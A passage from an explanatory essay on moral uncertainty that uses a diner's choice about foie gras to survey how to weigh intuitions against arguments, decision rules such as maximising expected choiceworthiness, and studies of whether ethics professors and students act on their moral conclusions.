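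He acknowledges that common sense is often wrong, but Jane still needs a reason to think that she is more reliable. The fact that people are bad at philosophy isn't such a reason, since she may be bad at it too. She should test an unusual view by trying to convince a broad range of impressive people. Winning an argument isn't enough, because a brilliant creationist could easily out-argue an ordinary high-school student who believes in evolution, and the student should hardly change his mind.

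Beckstead would also give some weight to opinions that people can't defend well, because customs can work for reasons nobody knows. In Java, villagers treated night blindness by dropping the juice of roasted lamb's liver into children's eyes. Then they fed the children the rest of the liver, though they didn't consider this part of the treatment. Liver is rich in vitamin A, and a lack of vitamin A was causing the blindness.

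Jane's horror at infanticide might similarly reflect more wisdom than any defence she could give of it. On Beckstead's view, she should keep it unless the case against it would persuade trustworthy people who considered that case carefully. He finds it easy to convince people that a real bias, such as scope insensitivity, is affecting them. If cuteness explained most of people's horror at infanticide, Singer should have been able to convince them of that too. Few people have accepted Singer's view, which is some evidence against it, though many may have refused to consider it.

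That possibility is a serious problem for using this method in ethics. Beckstead says it works less well in areas where people aren't trying hard to be accurate, such as politics, religion and philosophy. His signs of trustworthiness could also have picked out many slaveholders, who were often rich and well educated. He could reply that the method should use the beliefs they would have held if they had considered the evidence honestly, but then Jane has to predict the results of a kind of ideal reflection.

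### Calculating with odds

Jane can compare an intuition with other people's opinions more precisely if she is willing to estimate how reliable each one is. Suppose she starts with even odds on whether force-feeding geese is wrong. It seems wrong to her, and intuitions like this one are right 70 percent of the time. Her odds become 7 to 3, which is a probability of 0.7. Three people then tell her that it is wrong, and each is right 60 percent of the time. If they reached their views independently, each multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5:

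7/3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 7.875, or a probability of about 0.89.

If all three were repeating one source that is right 60 percent of the time, she should multiply her odds by 1.5 only once, which gives 3.5 to one, a probability of about 0.78.

This calculation assumes that each source is equally reliable whether or not force-feeding is wrong. It also assumes that the errors in Jane's intuition and the other opinions are independent, which would be false if Jane and the others all shared an upbringing. The result also depends on starting with even odds. If Jane had started at nine to one against, her intuition and the three independent opinions would have brought her only to a probability of 0.47.

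Jane doesn't know these reliabilities, so she should check how much the answer depends on them:

| Her intuition is right | Each person is right | Three independent people | One shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.41 | 0.61 |

If people are wrong about geese more often than they are right, their agreement should make her less confident in the view they share, especially when they judge independently.

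She could also average over the possibilities. For a single intuition, only the average matters, so if she thinks hers is equally likely to be right 50 or 90 percent of the time, she can treat it as right 70 percent of the time. The average isn't enough when several people may all be good or all be bad judges. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the three are each right 80 percent of the time or each right only 40 percent of the time. Their average is still 60 percent, but her final probability falls from 0.89 to 0.86.

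She may also not know whether the three are independent. If she thought beforehand that there was an even chance they were repeating one source, she should end up at 0.80, not halfway between 0.78 and 0.89. People who repeat one source always agree and independent people often don't, so the fact that the three agree makes it more likely that they share a source.

Reflection can enter the calculation in the same way. Suppose Jane also finds an argument that force-feeding is permissible, and that arguments this good are right 80 percent of the time. The argument divides her odds that force-feeding is wrong by four. If the three people were independent, her probability falls from 0.89 to 0.66, so she should still think it is wrong. If they shared a source, it falls from 0.78 to 0.47, so she should lean very slightly towards thinking it is permissible.

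### When to accept a repugnant conclusion

Jane can assess Tooley's argument from its premises, without estimating how often good arguments are right. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that rights depend on the capacity for desire, and independently 90 percent sure that newborns can't desire to go on living. The probability that both premises are true is 0.81. If both are true, the conclusion must be true, so the argument rules out 81 percent of the ways it could have been false. That multiplies the conclusion's odds by 1/0.19, or about 5.3.

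If her horror had made her 99 percent sure that newborns have a right to life, she should still be about 95 percent sure after hearing the argument. The probability that both premises are true falls from 81 percent to about 4 percent, so she should conclude that at least one is false, even if she can't say which. The argument would bring her to even odds only if she had been about 99.5 percent sure of each premise. But if she gave her horror no weight as evidence and started from even odds, she should end up 84 percent sure that newborns have no right to life.

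So what Jane should believe depends mainly on how far she can trust her horror once she has checked it for bias. Singer's three reasons deserve some weight, particularly the fact that other societies accepted infanticide. However, utilitarians, Kantians and religious believers mostly share her conviction, and adults gain little by holding it. Even if Jane lowered her confidence from 99 percent to 90, she should still think newborns probably have a right to life. The case of the coma patient gives her a separate reason to doubt Tooley's principle, so she should keep her conviction.

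People's revulsion at Julie and Mark, the siblings in Haidt's story, deserves less trust because evolution explains it well. Huemer thinks such revulsion is hardly evidence, so a moderately good argument that consenting adults may do as they like should outweigh it.

The same is true when the people who reject a conclusion would have to give something up if they accepted it. Singer imagines someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond and doesn't help because he would get his clothes muddy and miss a lecture. Almost everyone thinks this is seriously wrong, but few people think the same of spending money on luxuries instead of saving starving children abroad. Unger argues that people judge the cases differently because the drowning child's suffering is more conspicuous, a difference that hardly anyone considers morally relevant.

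The judgment that people may keep their money is the best candidate to give up, because it is the one that benefits those who make it, although a sceptic could conclude that people should trust none of these judgments. Jane should probably accept that giving nothing is seriously wrong. Singer and Unger go further and hold that failing to give away almost everything is comparable to murder. Their conclusion needs more premises, including that killing is no worse than letting someone die, and each additional premise weakens the argument.

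Many people would also find it absurd to call eating foie gras a serious wrong. But most of them eat animals and so have something to lose if it is one. Jane should therefore need a much weaker argument to override their reaction than to override her horror at infanticide.

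## How should one choose while moral uncertainty remains?

Jane often has to order before she has settled the moral question. In her original dilemma she can order the risotto, because she would enjoy it just as much and it is permissible on every view she takes seriously. The choice is harder if she would enjoy the foie gras slightly more. Suppose that after weighing her intuitions, the arguments and other people's opinions, she has a credence of 0.51 that geese don't matter morally and 0.49 that they do. The foie gras is better than the risotto by 1 unit if geese don't matter, because of the extra pleasure, and worse by 100 units if they do. These numbers are illustrative and measure choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a given moral theory.

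### Do her doubts make any difference?

Externalists deny that a person's moral beliefs affect what she ought to do. They think that if geese matter morally, Jane ought to order the risotto, no matter how sure she is that they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden among the externalists.

Externalists can accept that doubt about nonmoral facts affects what someone ought to do. In a case by Frank Jackson, a doctor has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. She ought to prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would be better. The dispute is over whether moral doubt should make people cautious in the same way.

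Weatherson thinks it shouldn't, because someone who hedges is motivated by a concern to avoid wrongdoing, whatever that turns out to be. He considers this a kind of fetish, since a good person cares about things like the suffering of geese. Sepielli and Amelia Hicks have both replied to him. Hicks argued in 2019 that hedging can be an appropriate response to moral uncertainty even if an act has moral worth only when the agent responds to moral reasons. Jane's motive also needn't be so abstract, since she may avoid foie gras for the sake of the goose, in case its pain matters.

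Harman objects that if what people ought to do depended on their moral beliefs, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse terrible acts. Sepielli replies, as he does about the confident Nazi, that only well-grounded confidence counts. Alexander Guerrero goes further with a principle he calls "Don't Know, Don't Kill", which says that a person is to blame for killing something that might have moral status. On this principle, moral uncertainty can add to people's obligations. Krister Bykvist argues that a person who does what she believes is right deserves some credit even if she is mistaken, because she is being conscientious or responding rationally to her beliefs.

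Abelard Podgorski's objection to externalism concerns cases in which a person's moral and non-moral beliefs depend on each other. As an illustration, suppose Jane thinks it equally likely that geese matter and that they don't. She is certain that a wise friend has found the right answer and sealed it in an envelope. Someone offers her a deal whose effects depend on what the friend wrote:

| The friend wrote | Effect on people | Effect on geese | Total if geese matter | Total if they don't |
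|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geese matter | +3 | −5 | −2 | +3 |
| Geese don't matter | −2 | +5 | +3 | −2 |

An externalist applies the true moral theory to Jane's non-moral credences, which are 0.5 for each answer the envelope might contain. The deal has an expected value of 0.5 on either theory, so the externalist concludes that she ought to accept it. But Jane knows that the friend is right and that the envelope therefore contains the correct answer, whether or not geese matter. The total is −2 in both cases, so she is certain to make things worse by accepting.

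Podgorski thinks that existing views on both sides have trouble with such cases, but that only people who take moral uncertainty into account can use his solution. Pamela Robinson replied in 2021 that existing arguments had not shown the problem to be decisive against the other side. An externalist might, for example, ask what Jane should believe about the envelope if she assumed the true theory. That would solve the puzzle, but it wouldn't help Jane, who doesn't know which theory to assume.

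### Following the likeliest theory

The simplest rule that does take account of Jane's beliefs is My Favourite Theory, on which she should follow the moral theory she has the most credence in. It permits the foie gras, because she is 51 percent sure that geese don't matter. Many people seem to follow something like it when they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and act accordingly. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that the rule leads to consistent choices over time without requiring comparisons of value across theories.

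An obvious complaint is that the rule is reckless, because it lets Jane ignore a 49 percent chance of a serious wrong for the sake of a slightly nicer dinner. The rule's verdict also depends on how she counts theories. Suppose her 0.51 is split between two theories that agree about geese but disagree about lying, with credences of 0.26 and 0.25. If the view that geese matter remains a single theory at 0.49, it is now her favourite, and she must order the risotto even though her opinion of geese hasn't changed.

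Gustafsson defended the rule against both complaints but later gave it up for another reason. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) describes someone who has equal credence in two theories and is about to read a paper with a strong new argument for one of them. Suppose the paper will raise her credence in that theory to 0.6. She will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a bold one, worth 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other.

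My Favourite Theory tells her to choose the bold option whatever the paper concludes. If the first theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the paper supports it, so the expected value of this plan on that theory is

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

The safe plan is worth 4. The same calculation applies if the second theory is true, so she knows before opening the paper that her plan has a lower expected value than the alternative, whichever theory is correct. Her options oddly depend on what the paper concludes, but Gustafsson also gives a more complicated case in which they don't. The argument doesn't require comparing one theory's units with another's, so defenders of the rule can't dismiss it by denying that such comparisons make sense.

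Under My Favourite Option, people choose whichever option is most likely to be right. Splitting a theory in two no longer changes the choice, but the rule also permits the foie gras, which has a 51 percent chance of being the better dish. If Jill followed this rule, she would gamble with her patient's life, because drug A has no chance of being the best drug.

Ranking options by which is more probably better can also produce a cycle. Suppose Jane gives equal credence to three theories. The first ranks foie gras above risotto and risotto above fish, the second ranks risotto above fish and fish above foie gras, and the third ranks fish above foie gras and foie gras above risotto. Foie gras is then probably better than risotto, risotto is probably better than fish, and fish is probably better than foie gras, each with a probability of two-thirds.

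### Weighing the stakes

People wear seatbelts although they don't expect to crash, because a crash would be so much worse than a little discomfort. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, uses this comparison to explain the appeal of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Jane multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total:

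EC(*A*) = Σ P(*T*) · *c*ₜ(*A*),

where P(*T*) is her credence in theory *T* and *c*ₜ(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of option *A* according to that theory. If the risotto counts as 0, the foie gras scores

0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × (−100) = 0.51 − 49 = −48.49,

so she should order the risotto. With these stakes, she would have to be more than 99 percent sure that geese don't matter before the rule let her order the foie gras.

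The same method can handle her non-moral doubts. *Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain* describes Devon, who has a credence of 0.25 that fish matter morally and is choosing between fish curry and tofu curry. He thinks that buying the fish curry has an 80 percent chance of harming fish, which would be worth −100 if fish matter, and a 95 percent chance of giving him enjoyment worth 10. The fish curry's expected choiceworthiness is 0.25 × 0.8 × (−100) + 0.95 × 10 = −10.5. The tofu curry has a 10 percent chance of harming fish and a 50 percent chance of giving him the same enjoyment, so it scores 2.5. He should buy the tofu curry, although he thinks fish probably don't matter morally.

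Some moral theories don't give options numerical values that can be multiplied by credences. Makins points out that the Ten Commandments don't assign a value of 10 to keeping the Sabbath or −50 to coveting. If a theory still ranks the options, philosophers can use the Borda rule, a voting method that gives an option one point for every option ranked below it and subtracts one for every option ranked above it. They then weight the points by credence in the theory.

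*Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain* adapts an example from MacAskill's doctoral thesis. Julia, a judge, is confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will probably riot if she acquits him. She has a credence of 0.35 in a utilitarian theory that ranks conviction first, acquittal second and a retrial last. She also has credences of 0.34 in common sense and 0.31 in a deontological theory, both of which rank acquittal first, a retrial second and conviction last. An option's Borda score under each theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Weighted by Julia's credences, the total scores are 1.3 for acquittal, −0.6 for conviction and −0.7 for a retrial. Under My Favourite Theory, she would convict, because the utilitarian theory is the one in which she has the most credence.

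### One scale for several theories

The figure of −48.49 depends on measuring both of Jane's theories in the same units. Dividing all of a theory's values by 1,000 doesn't change how it ranks options, including risky ones. If we did this only to the theory that assigns −100, that value would become −0.1 and the foie gras would score 0.51 − 0.049 = 0.461, so the rule would recommend it. The rule therefore gives no answer unless something determines how the two theories' units compare. Hedden thinks nothing can, and this is one of his reasons for being an externalist.

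For some pairs of theories, every exchange rate looks arbitrary. Total utilitarians want to maximise the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarians the average. If a unit of the sum counted the same as a unit of the average, the average view would have almost no effect on most choices, because one person's gain hardly changes the average of a large population. Gustafsson notes that any other rate seems arbitrary too.

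Some philosophers look for values that the competing theories share. Jane's two theories agree about the value of her pleasure and differ only over whether a goose's pain also counts. If she treats her pleasure as worth the same under both theories, she can compare the goose's pain with it.

Sepielli once thought we could set an exchange rate between two theories' values if the theories agreed on how some options compare. He now accepts an objection from Toby Ord and Hedden. Suppose the gaps between five options, from best to worst, are 1, 1, 4 and 4 on one theory and 4, 4, 1 and 1 on another. On both theories, the first two gaps are equal to each other, and so are the last two. If we set the exchange rate by treating the first gap as the same size on both theories, we must divide the second theory's values by four. But then the last gap is 4 on the first theory and 0.25 on the second, although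 we had just as good a reason to treat that gap as the same size on both.

Sepielli has more recently proposed that the comparison is often part of what a person believes. He imagines a student who learns about factory farming and begins to suspect that it is as bad as cruelty to people. She concludes that factory farming might be very bad, and it doesn't occur to her that cruelty to people might be less serious than she had thought. Her belief already includes a view of how the two theories compare. The proposal also works for Jane, but it gives little help to someone torn between utilitarianism and Kant's theory.

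MacAskill and colleagues, and Jennifer Carr, suggest that all moral theories share a single scale of choiceworthiness. Jane would then be uncertain where the foie gras belongs on that scale. If this is right, two theories could rank every possible act the same way and still disagree, because one treats everything as twice as important. It is hard to see what evidence could favour one over the other.

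Another approach adjusts the theories' scales so that each has influence in proportion to its credence. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equal on every theory. With only two dishes on the menu, this makes the stakes equal, so the rule favors the foie gras by 0.51 to 0.49. Sepielli objects that no one can treat a theory fairly or unfairly, and that one can't learn how much is at stake from a rule imposed from outside.

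In 2020 Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord proposed instead equalising the variance, which measures how widely a theory's values spread around their average. To do this, Jane divides each theory's values by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. For the four example options in the table, the standard deviation is 2.5 on the theory that geese don't matter and about 51.7 on the theory that they do. The adjusted figures show how much better or worse each option is than the risotto.

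| Option | Geese don't matter | Geese matter | Adjusted, don't matter | Adjusted, matter | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order foie gras | 1 | −100 | 0.40 | −1.93 | −0.74 |
| Order risotto | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit a sick friend | 4 | 40 | 1.60 | 0.77 | 1.19 |
| Neglect the friend | −3 | −40 | −1.20 | −0.77 | −0.99 |

The foie gras now loses to the risotto, because the dinner is a minor matter on the first theory and a major one on the second. But if Jane included only the two dishes, each theory's gap would be two standard deviations and the foie gras would win again. The 2020 proposal avoids such shifts by using all possible options. Since there are infinitely many, someone has to decide how much weight to give each kind, and there may be no principled way to do that. Gustafsson's argument about plans also applies to this method.

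Jane's theories differ only over who counts, so she can use what they share to set a reasonable exchange rate between them without a general solution. Someone choosing between theories with nothing in common has no equally good way to weigh them.

### A parliament of theories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a morally uncertain person imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Newberry and Ord develop this idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). A parliament might reach compromises without converting one theory's values into another's, but its decisions depend on the rules for bargaining.

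Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, take their rule from the mathematician John Nash. It selects the option, or the lottery between options, with the highest value of

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂,

where *u* is an option's value on each theory, *d* is its value if the delegates fail to agree, and *p* is the credence in the theory. Dividing all of one theory's values by 1,000 changes every option's score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which one wins. Splitting a theory into two identical copies makes no difference either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original credence.

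In one of their examples, option A is worth 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, option C is worth 0 on the first and 1 on the second, and option B is worth 0.7 on both. If failure to agree is worth 0 on both theories, A and C each score 0 and B scores 0.7. The rule selects B when the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. With a credence of 0.8 in the first theory, it selects a lottery with a 1/3 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of B.

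The rule does worse in Jane's case. When there are only two options and failure to agree means the worst result on each theory, the solution is a lottery that gives each option a probability equal to the credence in the theories that favor it. Jane would order the foie gras with a probability of 0.51, regardless of how much more the geese stand to lose. Choosing a different disagreement point can change this, but nothing determines what that point should be, because there are no real negotiations that could break down.

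The delegates would do better if they could bargain over many decisions at once. Those who think geese don't matter would lose little by giving up foie gras, so they could do so in return for support on something they care about more. The outcome therefore depends on which decisions they bargain over, and nobody can work out a bargain covering a lifetime's choices before choosing a meal.

Bargaining seems more natural when the person can divide what she has to give. Harry Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor whose theories disagree only over whether she should support global health or the long-term future. If she has 60 percent credence that she should support global health, one plausible proposal is to give it 60 percent of her money. In a forthcoming paper, Lloyd, Patrick Kaczmarek and Michael Plant note that philanthropists already distribute billions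 of dollars in roughly this way, and they defend the practice with a bargaining theory of their own.

In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call this an open question.

### Unlikely theories with enormous stakes

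Suppose Jane has a one in a million credence in a theory on which rice plants matter so much that eating risotto is a billion units worse than not eating it. This theory contributes −1,000 to the risotto's expected choiceworthiness, so the foie gras, at −48.49, becomes the better choice. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, or swamping, and it also arises with less eccentric theories. Greaves and Ord showed that as the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected value increasingly favours what the total view of population ethics recommends, even for people who think that view is unlikely.

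Jane could ignore any theory whose probability is below some threshold, but the threshold would be arbitrary, and she could get rid of almost any theory by dividing it into versions that each fall below it. She could instead put an upper limit on how much can be at stake. Saving a person's life would then count for less if others had already survived, and she would have to be extremely cautious about risks when things were already going nearly as well as the limit allows.

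There is a simple argument that some fanaticism is correct. Suppose Jane can either give one unit of well-being to one person chosen at random from a million, or take a one in a million chance of giving all of them slightly more than one unit. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way, and would gain slightly more if they did benefit under the second option, so it seems better for everyone. Yet choosing it is fanatical, because it gives up a certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one.

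On the other side, fanatics must sometimes prefer a gamble to each of its possible results, which can lead them to make a series of choices certain to turn out worse than another available series. Both positions therefore have unwelcome consequences.

Makins would avoid the problem by having Jane ask how much she would desire an option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. Even if she supposed that rice mattered enormously, her desire to spare it might not be a billion times as strong as her desire for a nice meal. Her desires would also provide a common scale for different theories. However, a diner who cared little about morality could then rationally order the foie gras. Makins can accept this, because he is asking what it is rational to do, but it makes his rule less useful to someone who wants to know how to avoid doing wrong.

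Jane's doubt about geese isn't a case of fanaticism, because a credence of 0.49 is far higher than one in a million. Any rule that let her ignore it would also have to let people ignore one of the two possible results of a coin toss.

### Uncertainty about the rules

Jane may also be unsure which of these rules is right. If so, she seems to need another rule for choosing between rules, and could be unsure about that one as well. Weatherson thinks this regress defeats the whole project. MacAskill and Ord leave uncertainty about the correct decision theory aside in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*

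Sepielli replies that people who ignore moral uncertainty have the same difficulty. Jill could be unsure how cautious to be about the drugs, and then unsure how to deal with that, but nobody concludes that she may as well prescribe at random. He also thinks the rules may eventually converge on what to do, or at least on which options to rule out.

Philip Trammell proved in 2021 that, under certain fairly strong assumptions, the scores given by higher and higher rules do converge. For example, suppose one rule scores an option at 10 and another scores it at 0. Two higher rules each take a weighted average of those scores. One gives the first score 60 percent of the weight and the other gives it 40 percent, so their results are 6 and 4. If two further rules average these results in the same way, they get 5.2 and 4.8, and the next two get 5.04 and 4.96. Jane may never find out which rule is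 correct, but after a few steps her choice of rule hardly changes the score. The scores converge because each rule averages the ones below it on a common scale. A rule that doesn't average, such as My Favourite Theory, would not bring them together in this way.

### When is it worth thinking longer?

Jane could also put off the decision and try to learn more. The value of doing so is the expected value of choosing after she learns more, minus the expected value of choosing now. If she could learn for certain whether geese matter, she would have a 0.51 chance of finding out that they don't. She would then order the foie gras, which would be 1 unit better than the risotto. Otherwise she would order the risotto, as she would have done anyway. Certainty is therefore worth only 0.51 units to her, so she shouldn't delay her dinner to get it.

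Real inquiry is less reliable than that. Suppose a week of reading would give her an answer that is right 80 percent of the time, whichever answer is true. If she concluded that geese don't matter, her credence that they do would fall from 0.49 to about 0.19, which is still far too high for her to order the foie gras. For this decision, then, the reading is worth nothing. It would have to be right about 99 percent of the time to change her order.

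More is at stake when she decides where to give money. Suppose a gift to a charity for people is worth 10 units on either theory, while a gift to a charity for farm animals is worth 30 if the animals matter and nothing if they don't. If her credence that they matter is 0.49, the gift to the animal charity has an expected value of 14.7, which is more than 10, so she should choose it if she has to give today.

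If she reads for a week first, she has a 0.494 chance of concluding that the animals matter and a 0.506 chance of concluding that they don't. If she concludes that they matter, she should choose the animal charity, which contributes 0.49 × 0.8 × 30 = 11.76 to the expected value of waiting. Otherwise she should choose the charity for people, which contributes 0.506 × 10 = 5.06. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 16.82, which is 2.12 units more than giving now, and she should read first if the delay reduces that value by less than 2.12. She should read first if waiting would reduce the good her gift could do by 5 percent, but give now if it would reduce it by 20 percent.

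These figures depend on the two theories being comparable and on how reliable a week's reading is. If the reading led Jane to the right answer only 60 percent of the time, she would choose the animal charity whatever she concluded, so the week would not improve this gift. But a reliable answer could also guide every later gift, so she has reason to spend longer on a question that will keep coming up.

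## Do people act on the moral conclusions they reach or are given?

Jane's week of reading is useful only if she then gives to the charity she concluded is better. Some philosophers think a sincere moral conclusion always motivates a rational person at least a little. Even if they are right, we need evidence about how people behave to know how strong that motivation is.

### Can a moral judgment leave someone unmoved?

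In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith argued that someone who judges an act to be right is motivated to do it, unless she is practically irrational. The motive can be weak, so a diner could judge that she ought to order the risotto and still order the foie gras because she wanted it more. She could also be so depressed that the judgment didn't motivate her at all, but Smith would count that as a kind of irrationality.

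Smith's main argument is that people's motives change when their moral judgments do. If a friend convinces a good and strong-willed voter that he has been backing the wrong party, the voter will normally want to vote for the other one. Smith thought the easiest explanation was that moral judgments bring motives with them.

David Brink defended the opposite view in the 1980s. He thought philosophers should take seriously the amoralist, who knows that some acts are wrong and doesn't care. If such a person is possible, moral judgments motivate only people who also want to be moral. Brink could explain Smith's voter in the same way, since a good person wants to do what is right. Smith answered with the charge of fetishism that Weatherson later made against hedging.

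Smith compared the amoralist to someone blind from birth who uses colour words correctly with the help of a machine. We might doubt that this person fully grasps what "red" means, and likewise that the amoralist really judges anything to be wrong. The comparison doesn't settle much, because although seeing colours is plausibly part of understanding them, Smith and Brink's disagreement was about whether caring is part of understanding wrongness.

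If Jane condemned foie gras and then ate it, she wouldn't be a counterexample to either view. Smith could say that her motive not to eat it was too weak, and Brink that she didn't care enough about morality. So psychologists who study conduct can tell her how much her moral conclusions are likely to affect what she does, but they can't easily show which philosopher is right.

### Do ethicists behave better than other professors?

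If moral conclusions change conduct, people who study ethics for a living might behave unusually well. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* sets out several possibilities. Philosophers might discover moral truths and act on them, or discover them and carry on as before, which Schwitzgebel and Rust call "motivationally ineffectual discovery". Reflection might also change neither their opinions nor their conduct, or they might adjust their opinions to excuse what they already do.

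They found that ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals. But 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal, compared with 33 percent of other philosophers and 45 percent of professors outside philosophy. These differences in eating were not quite statistically significant.

Still, only 27 percent of the ethicists who condemned eating mammals had eaten one at their last evening meal, compared with 52 percent of those who didn't condemn it. If only 19 percent of ethicists had condemned it, as in the departments outside philosophy, and each group had kept its eating habits, about 47 percent of ethicists would have eaten mammal meat that evening. This calculation is rough, and some ethicists may have condemned eating meat because they had already given it up.

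People also report behaving better than they do. Among respondents who said they ate mammals at one meal a week, 21 percent had done so the previous evening, although the figure would be at most 14 percent if their reports were accurate. Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent the professors emails that seemed to come from students. Of 122 respondents who claimed to answer every student email, only 31 percent answered all three. Some professors later explained that they had been thinking of students whose names they knew.

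In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) brought together 18 measures, many based on direct observation. They had checked voting records and unpaid conference fees, listened for talking during lectures, and counted the cups left behind afterwards. Fifteen measures showed no statistically significant difference between ethicists and others. When they pooled 17 of the 18 measures, they counted bad behaviour in 20.8 percent of 8,477 observations of ethicists and 21.1 percent of 9,568 observations of other philosophers. Given the margin of error, ethicists could have behaved up to 1.5 percentage points better or up to 0.8 points worse.

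The exceptions don't form a clear pattern. Ethics books were about one and a half times as likely as other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries, although the people who took them may not have been ethicists. Sixty-six percent of ethicists said they gave at least 3 percent of their income to charity, compared with 42 percent of other philosophers. Yet when a $10 donation was promised for replying to the survey, only the other philosophers became more likely to reply.

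Ethicists also didn't live up to their own opinions more consistently than the other professors. The overall correlation between what people approved of and what they did was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for the remaining professors, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ethicists had the highest correlation for voting and the lowest for charity.

This is good evidence that a career in ethics doesn't make people much better at the things Schwitzgebel and Rust measured. But many of those things are minor, and nobody measured whether ethicists are gentler with their children. The comparison also depends on ethicists having been much like their colleagues to begin with. If ethics attracts people with more to improve, studying it might have helped them catch up.

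All 18 measures came from one research group. Schönegger and Wagner then repeated the survey in German-speaking countries for *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2019). Ethicists there were stricter than their colleagues about eating meat and also reported eating less of it.

### A class about eating meat

An experiment can avoid the worry that people who become ethicists may differ from others to begin with. Until recently, there was little evidence on whether ethics classes change behavior. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed the direct evidence and found two laboratory studies of honesty and two sets of data on students' donations. These suggested that ethics classes had no overall effect, but he thought they were too limited to support a conclusion.

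*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports a larger test at the University of California, Riverside, with data from 1,143 students in four introductory philosophy courses. For one week, some discussion groups read an article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. The others read Singer's argument that people should give to charity instead of buying luxuries. Each group discussed its article for 50 minutes, and the students could also watch a video at home.

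Of the three philosophers, Cokelet and Singer predicted that students who discussed meat would buy substantially less of it, while Schwitzgebel, after years of studying ethicists, predicted no detectable change.

About a week later, 43 percent of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals was unethical, compared with 29 percent of the students who had discussed charity. The philosophers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for the 495 students who had paid with their student cards. They focused mainly on purchases of at least $4.99, because smaller ones were mostly snacks and drinks. Contrary to Schwitzgebel's prediction, meat fell from 52 to 45 percent of these purchases among students who had discussed meat, while it stayed at 52 percent among the others.

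Hardly any students became vegetarian. Only one clearly went from buying meat before the class to buying none afterwards, so most of the decline came from many students buying a little less. The decline lasted at least several weeks.

The philosophers also arranged for every student to get a $10 restaurant voucher. In each group, 10 percent of those who used it bought a meal without meat, but only 373 students used it, too few to rule out a change of a few percentage points. The receipts are better evidence, but they cover fewer than half of the students, and the assignment to groups was not fully random. The teaching assistants had chosen their topics, and everyone who taught the groups on meat was a vegetarian.

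According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspected that the vegetarian teaching assistants and classmates had influenced students most and rational argument least, while his co-authors thought argument had mattered more. The magazine also quoted a researcher named Strohminger, who could not rule out an unknown confounding variable and thought another nudge might reverse the effect.

For the follow-up, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, had 730 students read and discuss Rachels's article. About half of them also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Most of the teaching assistants now ate meat. The campus had purchase records for only 113 of these students, and the philosophers compared them with 226 students who weren't taking the courses. These are the shares of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat in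 the two studies:

| Students | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: discussed meat | 52% | 45% |
| 2020: discussed charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2023: discussed meat and saw the film | 51% | 37% |
| 2023: discussed meat without the film | 50% | 47% |
| 2023: not in the courses | 52% | 53% |

The small decline among students who didn't see the film could be due to chance. When Schwitzgebel and colleagues counted purchases of every size, the share with meat fell from 30 to 25 percent in that group, a drop that was only just statistically significant. The film may therefore have had a considerable effect on what students bought, though it had no detectable effect on their opinions. Students whose teaching assistants ate meat cut back about as much as those whose teaching assistants were vegetarian.

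The follow-up also describes a 2020 experiment by Jalil and colleagues with 215 economics students. Half of the classes heard about the effects of meat on health and the climate in a single session. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent of those students' campus meals, then returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year.

It is less clear that the students were acting on a moral conclusion. In the follow-up, students who agreed that factory-farmed meat is unethical bought meat in 35 percent of their larger purchases, compared with 50 percent for the rest. The class raised agreement from 37 to 54 percent. If nothing else changed, and agreeing lowered a student's share of purchases with meat by the full 15 percentage points, the overall share would have fallen by about 0.17 × 15, or 2.6 points, but it fell by 9.

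These figures are imprecise because so few students had receipts, and an argument can trouble someone who still disagrees with its conclusion. But the calculation suggests that many students bought less meat for some reason other than deciding that eating it was wrong. They may have felt disgusted, or noticed that their classmates were cutting back.

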